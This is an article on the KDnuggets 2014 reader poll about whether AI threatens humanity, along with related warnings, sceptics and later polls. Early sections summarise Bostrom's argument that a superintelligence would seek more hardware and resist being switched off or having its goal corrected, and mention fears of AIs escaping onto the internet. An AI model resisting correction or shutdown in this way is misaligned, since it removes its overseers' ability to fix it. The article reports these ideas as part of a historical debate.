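# The KDnuggets reader poll on whether artificial intelligence will be a threat to humanity

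## KDnuggets, its editor and the AI warnings of 2014

On 12 December 2014 KDnuggets, a news site and newsletter about data mining, data science and machine learning, asked its readers, "Will Artificial Intelligence be a threat to Humanity?" The question was unusual for the site, whose polls mostly concerned software, salaries and kinds of data. Ten days earlier the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had given similar warnings in the preceding months. KDnuggets' readers knew machine learning mainly as a tool for predicting things like which customers would leave or which transactions were fraudulent.

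### The editor and the site

Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro founded KDnuggets and still edited it in 2014. He earned a doctorate in computer science at New York University in 1984, with a thesis on self-organizing databases, and worked from 1985 to 1997 at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a large American telephone company. In 1989 he started a project there on finding useful patterns in large stores of records, which he called "knowledge discovery in databases" (KDD) and most people now call data mining. According to his KDnuggets biography, *Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*, he organized the first three KDD workshops, in 1989, 1991 and 1993, which grew into the KDD conferences. In 1998 he co-founded SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and he chaired it from 2005 to 2009.

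In an interview for the thirtieth anniversary of KDnuggets, Piatetsky-Shapiro recalled sending the newsletter's first issue, in 1993, to about 50 researchers who had attended that year's workshop. The "nuggets" were short items, likened to gold in the ore of data. A website followed in 1994 and moved to its own address in 1997, when he left GTE. He ran both as an unpaid sideline until 2000, and from 2001 he published the site with advertising while also working as a consultant.

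By 2014 the audience had spread far beyond researchers. *Profile KDnuggets Serves Analytics and Big Data Fields*, from INFORMS, an American society for operations research and analytics, gives over 770,000 unique visitors for 2013 and 279,000 for the first quarter of 2014. The newsletter of 17 December 2014, which announced the AI poll, gives a fair idea of what interested these readers. In it KDnuggets (2014) offered a ranking of the skills that employers wanted (SQL, Python, R, SAS and Hadoop led the platforms), a comparison of IBM's and Microsoft's analytics services, job advertisements from Boeing and Microsoft, and news of a contest to identify plankton in images.

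These are the interests of working analysts, and the site's own figures suggest that most of its readers worked in the field. *Data Scientists Salary Survey* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports a March poll of 230 respondents, of whom 47% were data scientists or data miners, 22% were analysts and 18% managed teams of them. Only 4.3% were academic researchers. A salary poll may well put off professors and students, so the real share of academics among the readers was perhaps higher, but it is very unlikely to have been close to a majority.

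Each KDnuggets reader poll was a question on a web page that any visitor could answer, so the voters were self-selected. The site had run polls since at least 2000, and not only on professional topics. KDnuggets (2000) lists one on text-mining packages and another on whether Al Gore or George W. Bush should be president. A poll usually stayed open for about two weeks, judging by the opening and closing dates in KDnuggets (2007). The newsletter announced the question in one issue and the results in a later one. For example, in KDnuggets' *2014* (2014), an index of the year's issues, "Languages for data mining?" heads the issue of 6 August and "4 main analytics languages" heads the issue of 20 August.

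Each results page gave the number of votes and the percentage for each answer, often with a split by region or employment. KDnuggets' *Data types/sources analyzed* (2014), for example, reports 264 votes, with 47% of voters in the United States and Canada, 26% in Europe and 13% in Asia. The salary poll had splits by region, role and type of employer. The annual software poll drew far more voters, over 3,000 in June 2014, though KDnuggets' *What Analytics, Data Mining, Data Science software/tools you used* (2014) also records that many vendors had asked their users to vote.

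Karl Rexer, whose consulting firm ran a longer survey of data miners, said in *Karl Rexer Interview on the state of Analytics* (Ajay, 2013) that the single-question polls "provide a pulse on people's views of topical issues." AI risk was a topical issue by the end of 2014.

### The warnings

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, though perhaps no better than a competent person. Much of the worry in the book is about what happens if machines keep improving after they reach AGI.

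The central argument starts from the claim that a machine can be intelligent without having good values. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but thinks it "probably technically easier" to build one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. Such a machine would not be hostile to people, but it would compute more digits with more hardware and energy, and fewer if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal. It would therefore have a reason to seek more hardware and to resist being switched off. If the machine is weaker than its makers, they can notice the mistake and fix it. But a machine far more capable than its makers could foresee the repair and block it, so a goal that differs from theirs might be impossible to correct. In *Superintelligence*,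 Bostrom compares our position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Musk brought the book to a much larger public. On 3 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." A second tweet the same day expressed the hope that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", which he thought "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.)

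Musk made his best-known remarks at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Friday 24 October. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. He also guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI could do harm. His practical proposal was milder. He leaned towards "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", according to the fuller quotation in *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (University of Georgia Institute for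 Artificial Intelligence, 2015).

Earlier in the year, Hawking had written a newspaper article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In it he called dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction "potentially our worst mistake in history". His best-remembered warning came on 2 December, when the BBC asked about the new system that Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, used to speak. Its software learned his habits and suggested his next word. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By "full" he seems to have meant roughly what AGI means, a machine that can match or surpass people. He said such a machine would "take off on its own" and keep redesigning itself at an increasing rate, while humans,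 limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

Neither Musk nor Hawking offered much of an argument in these remarks, which is unsurprising for a tweet and an answer to a question about a speech device. Readers had to go to Bostrom's book for the reasoning. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage complained that mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas "abound" despite all the attention they had received.

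### The sceptics

In February 2014, before these warnings, KDnuggets presented the opposing view to its readers in an interview with Yann LeCun. LeCun was a pioneer of deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind much of the recent progress in AI), and Facebook had just hired him to direct its AI laboratory. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked whether we would reach the Singularity. KDnuggets used this word, as in its earlier poll *Singularity* (2009), for the point at which machines become smarter than humans, but the interview question concerned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, which involves runaway technological progress.

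LeCun expected machines to eventually rival humans in intelligence, but he did not "really believe in the singularity". He thought futurists left out the friction that slows exponential growth. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A sigmoid, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is very nearly eᵗ for large negative t but later levels off, so it is very hard to tell the two apart early on. A singularity in the strict sense needs even steeper growth, such as 1/(T − t), which has an asymptote and reaches infinity at a fixed date T. The history of AI supported LeCun's doubts, since perceptrons, rule-based systems and earlier neural networks had each set off a round of unbounded optimism and then a backlash.

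Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, answered the warnings in November. "I say, relax. Chill," he wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes his view that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought the worry came from mistaking advances in deep learning for progress towards a "sentient volitional intelligence", one with a will of its own, which he considered a different and enormously harder thing to build. Deep learning had made real advances in sorting inputs into classes and fitting curves to data over time. A machine could now tell whether a picture showed a cat, or predict from rising temperatures that a part in a jet engine was about to fail.

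Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that stuck. "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil," he said in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on the problem for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: it might be pressing in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where, Fortune (2016) reported, he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

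Ng also had a technical reason. English-to-Chinese translation systems had "read" far more parallel text than any person could in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. So people must learn in a very different way, and human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", not just more data and faster chips.

Much of this does not address Bostrom's argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, wrote in December 2014 that neither he nor Bostrom thought human-level AI was near. They expected it later than AI scientists tended to. Muehlhauser added in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that they did not imagine a machine waking up malicious, so "evil" was the wrong word, though Musk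 had encouraged it by talking of a demon. They argued that making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research, which is a reason to start while the danger is distant. Both camps could therefore agree that the systems of 2014 were narrow. Muehlhauser and Ng disagreed about whether early work could achieve anything, and nobody had much evidence on that. Muehlhauser conceded that the technical problem might come to look easier, or that countries might solve it together, as they had with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

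AI researchers were also divided among themselves. Russell, Hawking's co-author, had co-written the leading AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google. But many others in the field shared Ng and Brooks's doubts. After the year's headlines, the University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence emailed a few questions to its students, faculty, alumni and associates and received just over 70 replies. Of these, 68% did not believe that AI would ever pose a significant threat to the existence of human life. Among the 11 current or former faculty who answered, 9 saw no existential threat, but 7 thought research into AI's negative effects was worthwhile. The institute called its survey unscientific.

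Ng's bigger worry was that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm labour. Piatetsky-Shapiro raised the same concern some years later in the anniversary interview for KDnuggets, saying that AI could take over most jobs and that the resulting unemployment and inequality could "destabilize societies and destroy democracies".

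## The December 2014 poll: question, results and presentation

The poll was the first feature in the newsletter of 17 December, ahead of the ranking of job skills. The notice in KDnuggets consisted of the question "Will Artificial Intelligence be a threat to Humanity?" and the request "Please vote if you are human." The heading of the issue began with a shorter version, "Is AI a threat?" No other heading in the KDnuggets index of that year's 35 newsletters contains a question about a danger from AI.

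The KDnuggets archive of poll posts contains no results for the December 2014 poll. It has no posts between October 2014 and April 2015, but it also omits other polls from that autumn, so the site may well have published the results. The newsletter notice does not list the answer options.

The percentages in any results would have depended partly on which votes the site counted, as they did in a poll three months earlier. KDnuggets' *Data Science for Humans or for Machines?* (2014) reports 195 votes on the kind of data science readers had done in the past three years. Of these voters, 32% had worked only on "data science for humans", 30% mostly on it, and about 14% mostly or only on data science for machines.

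KDnuggets left out 13 votes for "None" when it calculated these shares. Including them would have lowered the 32% share only to 30%. Readers know what work they have done, but far more of them would probably be undecided about the future of AI. If the AI poll had a "don't know" option, the share of "yes" votes could depend a good deal on whether the editor counted the "don't know" votes.

### What counts as a threat to humanity

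The question is broader than the warnings that preceded it. Hawking spoke of the end of the human race and Musk of an existential threat, but a reader could think both were wrong and still vote "yes" because of mass unemployment or autonomous weapons. KDnuggets' readers had already come across the concern about unemployment. In September the site had run a cartoon, "Robot Labor Day 2050", and introduced it by referring to "all the discussion about robots and automation taking over human jobs."

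The small University of Georgia survey shows that this ambiguity matters in practice. At least 5 of its 11 faculty respondents must have thought both that AI was no existential threat and that research into its negative effects was worthwhile. In the KDnuggets poll, they could reasonably have voted "no" with Hawking's warning in mind or "yes" with the negative effects in mind.

The question also specified no time frame. Brooks thought malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years, but someone who agreed with him could still expect AI to become a threat eventually. By contrast, KDnuggets specified a year, 2025, when it asked in 2015 whether data scientists would be unemployed.

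The word "threat" is also open to interpretation, because it describes a possibility of harm. Suppose two readers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One votes "yes" because they consider a 5% chance of catastrophe a serious threat, and the other votes "no" because things will almost certainly be fine. They agree about the chance of catastrophe and differ only in how much risk they will accept before they call it a threat. A yes-or-no answer can't separate a reader's estimate of the risk from their tolerance for it, and more detailed options would have helped only if they mentioned how likely or how bad the harm was.

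Other pollsters chose narrower wording at about the same time. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014), published three days after the KDnuggets poll opened, concerns whether AI will "probably lead to the end of the human race", which specifies the severity and, roughly, the probability. Anyone who agrees with that statement ought to agree that AI will be a threat to humanity, but the reverse does not follow. So if the same people had answered both questions, KDnuggets should have got at least as many "yes" votes as YouGov. In April 2015 Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines "could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence". This question also specifies extinction, but it measures worry and, like KDnuggets' question, leaves the date open. KDnuggets (2018) later used the narrower language itself, referring to "existential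 risks for humanity" in connection with Musk and Hawking.

Many voters in December 2014 probably took the question in Hawking's sense, because his remark had been widely reported ten days earlier. But the wording allowed other readings, and nothing in the newsletter notice suggested a particular one.

### The editor's joke and the cartoon

Piatetsky-Shapiro's newsletter notice cited nobody and gave no arguments. He had provided more information five years earlier, when the site asked about the Singularity. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2009) included one sentence on scientists who wanted limits on AI research and another on those who thought superintelligence would help people.

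"Please vote if you are human" is a joke about who has a stake in the answer, and about online polls, where an automated program can vote as easily as a person. Readers were thinking about bots that week. The list of top tweets in the same newsletter opened with one about Google's new CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated programs out, which asked people to pick out a bunny. We can infer little from the joke about what the editor thought of the danger. KDnuggets used it again in 2019 ("If you are human, please vote") for a poll about data science skills.

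On 11 January 2015 the site returned to the subject with a cartoon. The caption in KDnuggets' *Cartoon* (2015) includes the advice to "say Hello, Singularity, and sit up straight during your relevance interview." According to the accompanying line, the cartoon is about what might happen when AI achieves Singularity, "and how relevant human skills will be." The joke imagines people applying to a superior machine for permission to be useful, as they might apply to an employer. This is much closer to the Labor Day cartoon than to Bostrom, whose machine would have no reason to interview people. It also fits an audience of analysts, who had spent years making their skills relevant to employers and might reasonably wonder how long they would stay relevant.

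The post's only plain statement of opinion, made four days after the murders at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, is that KDnuggets supports the magazine and free speech, so it would be a mistake to read the cartoon as Piatetsky-Shapiro's forecast.

The sceptics in the AI debate seem to have got more room on KDnuggets than the other side. The site's list of posts tagged "AI" contains only two from between February 2014 and February 2016, the LeCun interview at the start and this cartoon. The tagging is patchy (the poll is missing too), so the site surely published more on AI. But LeCun had space to explain why he doubted the Singularity, while Musk and Hawking got none in the newsletter notice. Piatetsky-Shapiro, who interviewed LeCun, did not say in the poll notice whether the answers had persuaded him.

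### The same risk in Dataconomy and insideBIGDATA

Two other outlets for data professionals took much more definite positions. Two days before the KDnuggets poll opened, the news site Dataconomy published a column by Matt Reaney, who ran a recruitment firm for big-data specialists. *Could Artificial Intelligence Take Over?* (Reaney, 2014) begins with friends who accuse him of helping the rise of the machines, "Terminator style", by finding jobs for the people who build them. He tells them that computers can produce numbers but cannot do the analysis a business needs, though he adds, "Not yet, anyway."

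The column then turns more serious. Reaney thought it would be foolish to ignore a warning from somebody like Hawking, and quoted both Hawking and Musk at length. He also asked what would happen if an AI worked out that people saw it as a threat and moved to defend itself. This is the part of Bostrom's argument about resisting being switched off, but without his explanation of why a machine would have any goal to protect. Reaney's example of progress was a program from Viv Labs, a company started by some of the people behind Apple's Siri, which was supposed to teach itself. He conceded that human-level AI might take well over the two decades that Kurzweil expected, because computers had made so little progress with common sense, and he called it "a possibility". The next and last line of the column is "Not a question of if, but when," though he had given no reason for moving from possible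 to certain.

Dataconomy also reported Musk's warnings in *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern*, which quotes him as saying that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea" how fast AI was advancing. Musk acknowledged that the leading companies recognized the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety", but he was less sure that they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet.

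In January 2016, Daniel Gutierrez, a practising data scientist and the managing editor of insideBIGDATA, dismissed fears about AI in the site's article *Dispelling the Killer AI Myth*. He put the phrase "threat to humanity" in quotation marks and treated it as another name for machines that decide to kill people. So at least one member of KDnuggets' natural audience took the phrase, which the poll question also used, in its most extreme sense.

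Much of Gutierrez's case was that the people giving the warnings lacked relevant expertise. He wrote that Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and the software entrepreneur Bill Joy were brilliant in their own fields but had no direct experience with machine learning, AI or robotics. He quoted four AI researchers in response, namely Ng, LeCun, Michael Littman of Brown University and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He compared the attention given to the warnings with the equal billing that climate change deniers get beside climate scientists. That comparison would hold only if an overwhelming majority of experts were on one side, and four quotations don't establish that. He also claimed that people deeply involved in AI were not coming out in support of the idea, which was false because Stuart Russell had signed the newspaper article with Hawking in 2014.

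Gutierrez also argued from his experience programming neural networks. He could not conceive of his code suddenly "jump[ing] the tracks". He thought somebody or something would have to write a complex new "killer algorithm" on the spot for a self-driving car's network to turn into oncoming traffic to kill its passenger. This is a good reply to the idea that machines will spontaneously come to hate us, but it does not address Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which never departs from its program.

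Etzioni came closer to the real disagreement when he objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart machine will create its own goals and have a will of its own. Bostrom could accept the distinction, since the machine he describes gets its goal from its makers. But that machine needs enough freedom to act on its goal in the world, and a system that only answers questions has much less of that freedom. So Etzioni's point has some force as long as people choose to build systems that way.

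The experts Gutierrez quoted also had some concerns about AI. Littman thought there were real near-term ones, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy or power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off large numbers of people. Sam Altman, whom Gutierrez quoted on the newly founded OpenAI, said *The Terminator* was years away but expected "massive automation and job elimination" to be a challenge, and mentioned programs that could hack into computers far better than any human. Gutierrez took these remarks as support for his position, and they do support it on killer robots. But under KDnuggets' wording, a person with exactly these worries could have voted "yes".

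Several readers argued back in the comments. One, who claimed to be a reasonably prominent AI researcher, thought that AI researchers had a conflict of interest in discussing the dangers of their own success, and that engineers tend to call something impossible when they can't see how to do it themselves. As an example, this reader said that the engineers who made chips had been the loudest in predicting the end of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gutierrez answered that the conflict-of-interest charge was worn out, and asked how R or Python code could become self-aware. Another reader, Pierre Picard, asked whether military robots needed to be intelligent to threaten human life. A third, with decades of experience in robotics and machine vision, agreed with Gutierrez that there was no evidence of a real threat.

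Gutierrez advised anybody still worried to take Ng's online course in machine learning, after which "your fears will fade away guaranteed!" KDnuggets later found some evidence to the contrary among its own readers. Its *Optimism about AI improving society is high, but drops with experience* (2017) reported that readers who had spent four or more years developing AI systems were significantly less optimistic about AI's effect on society than the rest.

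## Other KDnuggets polls on the future of AI, 2009–2018

KDnuggets first asked its readers about smarter-than-human machines in March 2002, prompted by a new book by Rodney Brooks. Brooks, one of the sceptics in 2014, was then arguing that researchers would soon build robots to rival or surpass the human intellect. Of the 361 votes recorded in KDnuggets' *When will robots be smarter than humans?* (2002), 49% were for "never".

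The editor sided with the other half. In *Poll results*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) called smarter robots inevitable and thought the important question was "can we design those smart robots to be responsible to us?" Bostrom's book, published twelve years later, is largely about that question.

### The Singularity, August 2009

In July 2009 the New York Times reported that a group of computer scientists was debating limits on research that might lead humans to lose control of computer systems. MetaFilter's *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009) quotes the story, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". KDnuggets very probably based its next poll on this story, since it announced the poll under the heading "Will machines outsmart humans and can we control it?"

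Readers cast 144 votes on four options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity won't happen; machines will never become smarter than humans | 60 | 42% |
| It will be good; smarter machines will be our friends | 15 | 10% |
| It will be bad; smarter machines will pose a danger, so some AI research should be banned now | 6 | 4% |
| It will happen and we can't control it; a worldwide ban on AI research is impossible | 63 | 44% |

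To choose the third option, a reader had to expect smarter machines, think they would be dangerous and want a ban on some research, so the 4% who chose it may not include everyone who expected danger. A reader who expected danger but thought a ban was hopeless would have picked the fourth option, and no option fit a reader who expected danger and thought a ban was feasible but unwise. The fourth option doesn't mention danger, though "we can't control it" suggests some concern. If we assume that nobody who chose the first two options feared smarter machines, the number of voters who did could be anywhere from 6 to 69, or 4% to 48%.

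Three of the four options imply that machines will become smarter than humans, and 84 voters (58%) chose one of them. Only 15 of those 84 chose the option in which the machines are friendly.

KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2009) describes the vote as "almost equally split", with about 40% on each side, and gives no opinion from the editor, Piatetsky-Shapiro. In February 2011, the site asked who would win a match on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* between IBM's Watson computer and two human champions. KDnuggets' *IBM Watson vs Humans in Jeopardy* (2011) reports that 60% of 156 voters backed Watson, which did win. Piatetsky-Shapiro commented that a computer would win soon in any case, "because computers are getting smarter and faster, and humans are not."

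### The readers' own jobs, May 2015

Five months after the poll on the threat to humanity, KDnuggets asked when software would take over most of data scientists' expert-level tasks. According to *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?* (2015), 51% of 255 voters expected this within ten years. The most popular answer was five to ten years, with 28%, and 5.1% thought it had already happened. Another 18.8% said "never" and 6.3% said more than 50 years. If three voters had moved from under ten years to over ten, there would have been no majority for under ten years.

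The headline goes further than the question, which did not mention unemployment. Readers complained instead about the meaning of "expert-level". Katharina Morik argued that experts work just above whatever machines can already do, so the expert level rises with every subtask that software takes over. That definition makes the answer close to "never". Brian Stamper jokingly suggested defining expert-level tasks as whatever the winning answer implied. Piatetsky-Shapiro replied that the phrase should mean what PhD-level data scientists were doing at the time. This is a good clarification because it fixes the target at the work of 2015, but he made it after the vote, and we can't know how many voters had understood the question that way.

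KDnuggets repeated the question in early 2020, which gives the only direct comparison over time among these polls. *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020) reports that 58% of 636 participants expected automation within ten years, and the editor wondered whether AI would "always be 5-10 years away". If the 2020 voters had kept to the 2015 timetable, about half of them would have expected automation within five years, but only about a third did.

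The forecast looks much better at the end of 2026. Linacre (2026), in *Data Science in the Age of AI*, reports having "barely written a single line of code" in the past year, after previously spending most of the working day programming. Linacre develops Splink, a library for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. In one project, an AI agent learned new rules for deciding whether two names sound alike. It took about 20 prompts and replaced perhaps two weeks or more of human work. Linacre also recalls that the daily work was much the same in 2013 and 2023, so the forecast would have seemed to be failing after eight years.

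AI has also taken over some of the work above the level of coding. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), AI models designed experiments for eight open-ended machine-learning problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though the problems were fixed in advance. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

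The technical work also has gaps. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to pick the examples most useful for training a small language model. In tests of tool use, the agents' first choices beat random selection by less than two percentage points on average, and in tests of terminal commands, two of the ten agents did worse than random. The study did not compare the agents with human experts, who may find the task just as hard.

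In 2002, a reader named Gabor Melli had proposed a sharper test. He asked how soon a data-mining system would win the KDD Cup, the field's annual competition, given only the data, a description of the task and a time limit. He guessed it would happen within the decade. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes a similar test, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Two agents had 24 hours for each of three past competitions, without expert guidance. Neither won any of them, and their final entries ranged from 20th of 573 to 33rd of 37. In March 2026, an agent-built entry won a Kaggle competition on predicting customer churn, but according to NVIDIA's account, a human expert guided the agents.

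The majority in the 2015 poll was roughly right about the tasks, perhaps a year or two early, but the headline was wrong about the jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the number of American data scientists will grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, among the fastest rates of any occupation. The projection assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the bureau warns that its methods would probably fail if AI broke that pattern. It is weak evidence about 2035, but it shows that data scientists still had jobs in 2025. By 2021, KDnuggets readers were also distinguishing between tasks and jobs. In KDnuggets' *Relax! Data Scientists will not go extinct in 10 years* (2021), about 70% of over 3,800 voters expected demand for data scientists to rise over the decade, while 91% expected the role to change.

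### Better or worse, July 2017

In 2017 KDnuggets asked what increased automation and AI would do to society. Of 588 votes, 59% were for "better" and 14% for "worse". The remaining voters expected no significant change or were not sure.

The editor noted that a recent global survey had found almost the same thing, with 61% expecting society to become better. He almost certainly meant the survey that the chip designer Arm commissioned and reported in *Robots to Enhance, Not Replace Humans in Most Jobs*. It covered nearly 4,000 consumers, but only people with some knowledge of AI, and Elektor's *Who's afraid of AI?* (2017) adds that the pollsters removed anyone who thought AI would never have an impact. The share of pessimists differed more between the two polls than the share of optimists did. About 22% of Arm's respondents expected AI to worsen certain aspects of society, according to The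 Drum's *Global consumers reaching a better understanding of artificial intelligence* (2017). Pew Research Center (2017) found that worry about automation was more common than enthusiasm among American adults in general.

More than 60% of voters with less than four years' experience developing AI systems were optimistic, but the share was much lower among those with four years or more. The editor called this difference "unsettling".

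The experienced voters seem to have expected more harm from AI. KDnuggets found no significant trend in "no significant change" or "not sure", and since the shares must add up to 100%, most of the drop in "better" must have been matched by a rise in "worse". Another possible explanation is that people who build AI know it does less than its promoters promise. Experts are often more cautious in this way. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives 2061 as the year by which AI experts saw a 50% chance that a computer could do most human professions, compared with 2039 for non-experts. But voters who were cautious for this reason should have chosen "no significant change".

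The editor suggested paying more attention to developers, and compared them to the scientists who warned about the climate in the 1970s and waited 20 or 30 years for politicians and the public to listen. The comparison is poor in one respect, because those scientists studied the climate itself and could explain physically why carbon dioxide would warm it. Whether AI causes mass unemployment depends on wages, laws and employers' decisions, and someone who has spent five years building fraud detectors may know no more about these than anyone else.

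Developers do, however, learn how AI systems fail. They have seen a model do well in testing and then badly on real customers, or get the right answers because of some accident in the data, and they know how long such problems can go unnoticed. This makes experienced developers worth hearing on how far to trust the technology, including when hospitals and banks rely on it, but much less worth hearing on what will happen to employment.

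The split may also have less to do with AI than the editor thought. Experienced developers tend to be older, and perhaps more tired of the job. A year later, another KDnuggets poll found that job satisfaction among data professionals started high and dropped significantly after four years, the same point at which optimism fell in the 2017 poll. Experience also doesn't always lower readers' opinions. In KDnuggets' *AutoML Poll results* (2020), readers who had tried tools that automate machine learning rated them higher than those who had not.

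Another problem with the climate comparison is that it leaves open who the experts on AI's dangers are, so either side can use it. The only person the editor named as giving an unheeded warning was Musk, who was not a developer of AI systems. Eighteen months earlier, in insideBIGDATA, Gutierrez had used the same comparison against Musk and Hawking.

### A date for AGI, January 2018

The largest of the four polls asked when AGI would arrive and drew more than 1,200 votes. Of the voters, 22.5% said within ten years, 20.1% said 11 to 20 years, 23.9% said 21 to 50 years, 14.3% said 51 to 100 years, 7.5% said more than 100 years and 11.7% said "never". The median answer was 21 to 50 years. If the votes in that range were evenly spread, the median would be about 29 years, or 2047.

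The median Asian voter expected AGI in 11 to 20 years, and 60% of Asian voters expected it within 20 years, compared with 43% of all voters. In the 2015 poll, Asian voters had also expected data science to be automated sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, also found that Asian respondents expected machines to outperform humans much sooner than North Americans did.

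The editor introduced the results by writing that AGI "promises enormous benefits", such as curing diseases, giving people ample leisure and eliminating deaths in car accidents. He added that it "also poses existential risks for humanity, as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned." He gave concrete examples of the benefits but didn't explain how AGI might end humanity. Still, he stated the risks as fact and cited Musk and Hawking in support, rather than only reporting that they were worried.

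He then treated the Singularity, meaning an exponential increase in intelligence after AGI, as a separate question. This is reasonable for a poll about dates, but it left out the runaway improvement that Hawking had warned about. The editor also described the Asian voters as "even more optimistic about AGI" because they expected it earlier, though an early date is not obviously optimistic if AGI poses existential risks.

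One commenter, trylks, worried more about the owners of such a machine than about the machine itself. Trylks wrote that if a company owned something close to a god, its shareholders would have everything and everybody else would be their slave. But trylks thought this would never happen, because nobody could make money on the steps along the way.

### From 2009 to 2018

In 2009 the editor presented the danger as a dispute between "some scientists" and "others", without taking a side. By 2017 he was complaining that the public and politicians did not take Musk seriously, and in 2018 he wrote of existential risks in his own voice. His remarks from 2002 suggest that he had thought about control all along, so he may have become more willing to voice his concern rather than more worried. The polls, however, moved away from the subject of danger. One of the options in 2009 mentioned it, but in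 2018 readers could only choose a date.

The share of doubters seems to have fallen sharply, from 42% who thought in 2009 that machines would never become smarter than humans to 11.7% who said "never" to AGI in 2018. But AGI only has to match humans, and a voter could expect that without expecting machines to surpass them. The 2009 poll also offered no dates, so voters who thought it would take many centuries may have chosen "won't happen". The 2002 poll did offer dates, up to 1,000 years or more, and 49% still said "never", so the lack of dates can't explain the whole drop. Some of it probably reflects a real change of opinion or a change in KDnuggets' readership.

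No such comparison is possible for fear of AI. The 4% of readers in 2009 wanted a ban on some research, and the 14% in 2017 may have been thinking of unemployment, so neither figure measures the share of readers who would have called AI a threat to humanity in December 2014.

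## What a reader poll can show, beside surveys of researchers and the public

Readers chose whether to vote, and those choices can distort a poll as badly as vague wording can. In the 2017 KDnuggets poll on AI and society, 59% of 588 votes were for "better". If KDnuggets had picked 588 readers at random, the standard error of the 59% would be √(0.59 × 0.41 / 588), or about 2 percentage points, and the margin of error at 95% confidence would be 1.96 times that, or about 4 points. We could then be fairly confident that between 55% and 63% of all readers were optimists.

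But the formula only accounts for chance in drawing a random sample, and KDnuggets readers chose for themselves whether to vote. If a fraction p of readers are optimists, and optimists are r times as likely to vote as everybody else, their share of the votes will be rp / (rp + 1 − p). Nobody knows what r was in this poll. A result of 59% could come from a readership with only 42% optimists if r was 2, or from one with 74% if r was ½.

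A factor of two is plausible because very few readers voted. KDnuggets had 279,000 visitors in the first quarter of 2014. If it had about as many in 2017, roughly one in 500 voted. An evenly divided readership would then have produced the 59% if 0.25% of the optimists and 0.17% of the rest had voted, and a slight difference in enthusiasm could easily cause that gap. With a hundred times as many votes, the formula would give a margin of 0.4 points, but the bias would be just as large.

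Roser (2026) gives an example of how large such a bias can get in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In a poll of an opt-in online panel, which anyone can join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a known population, and found 3%.

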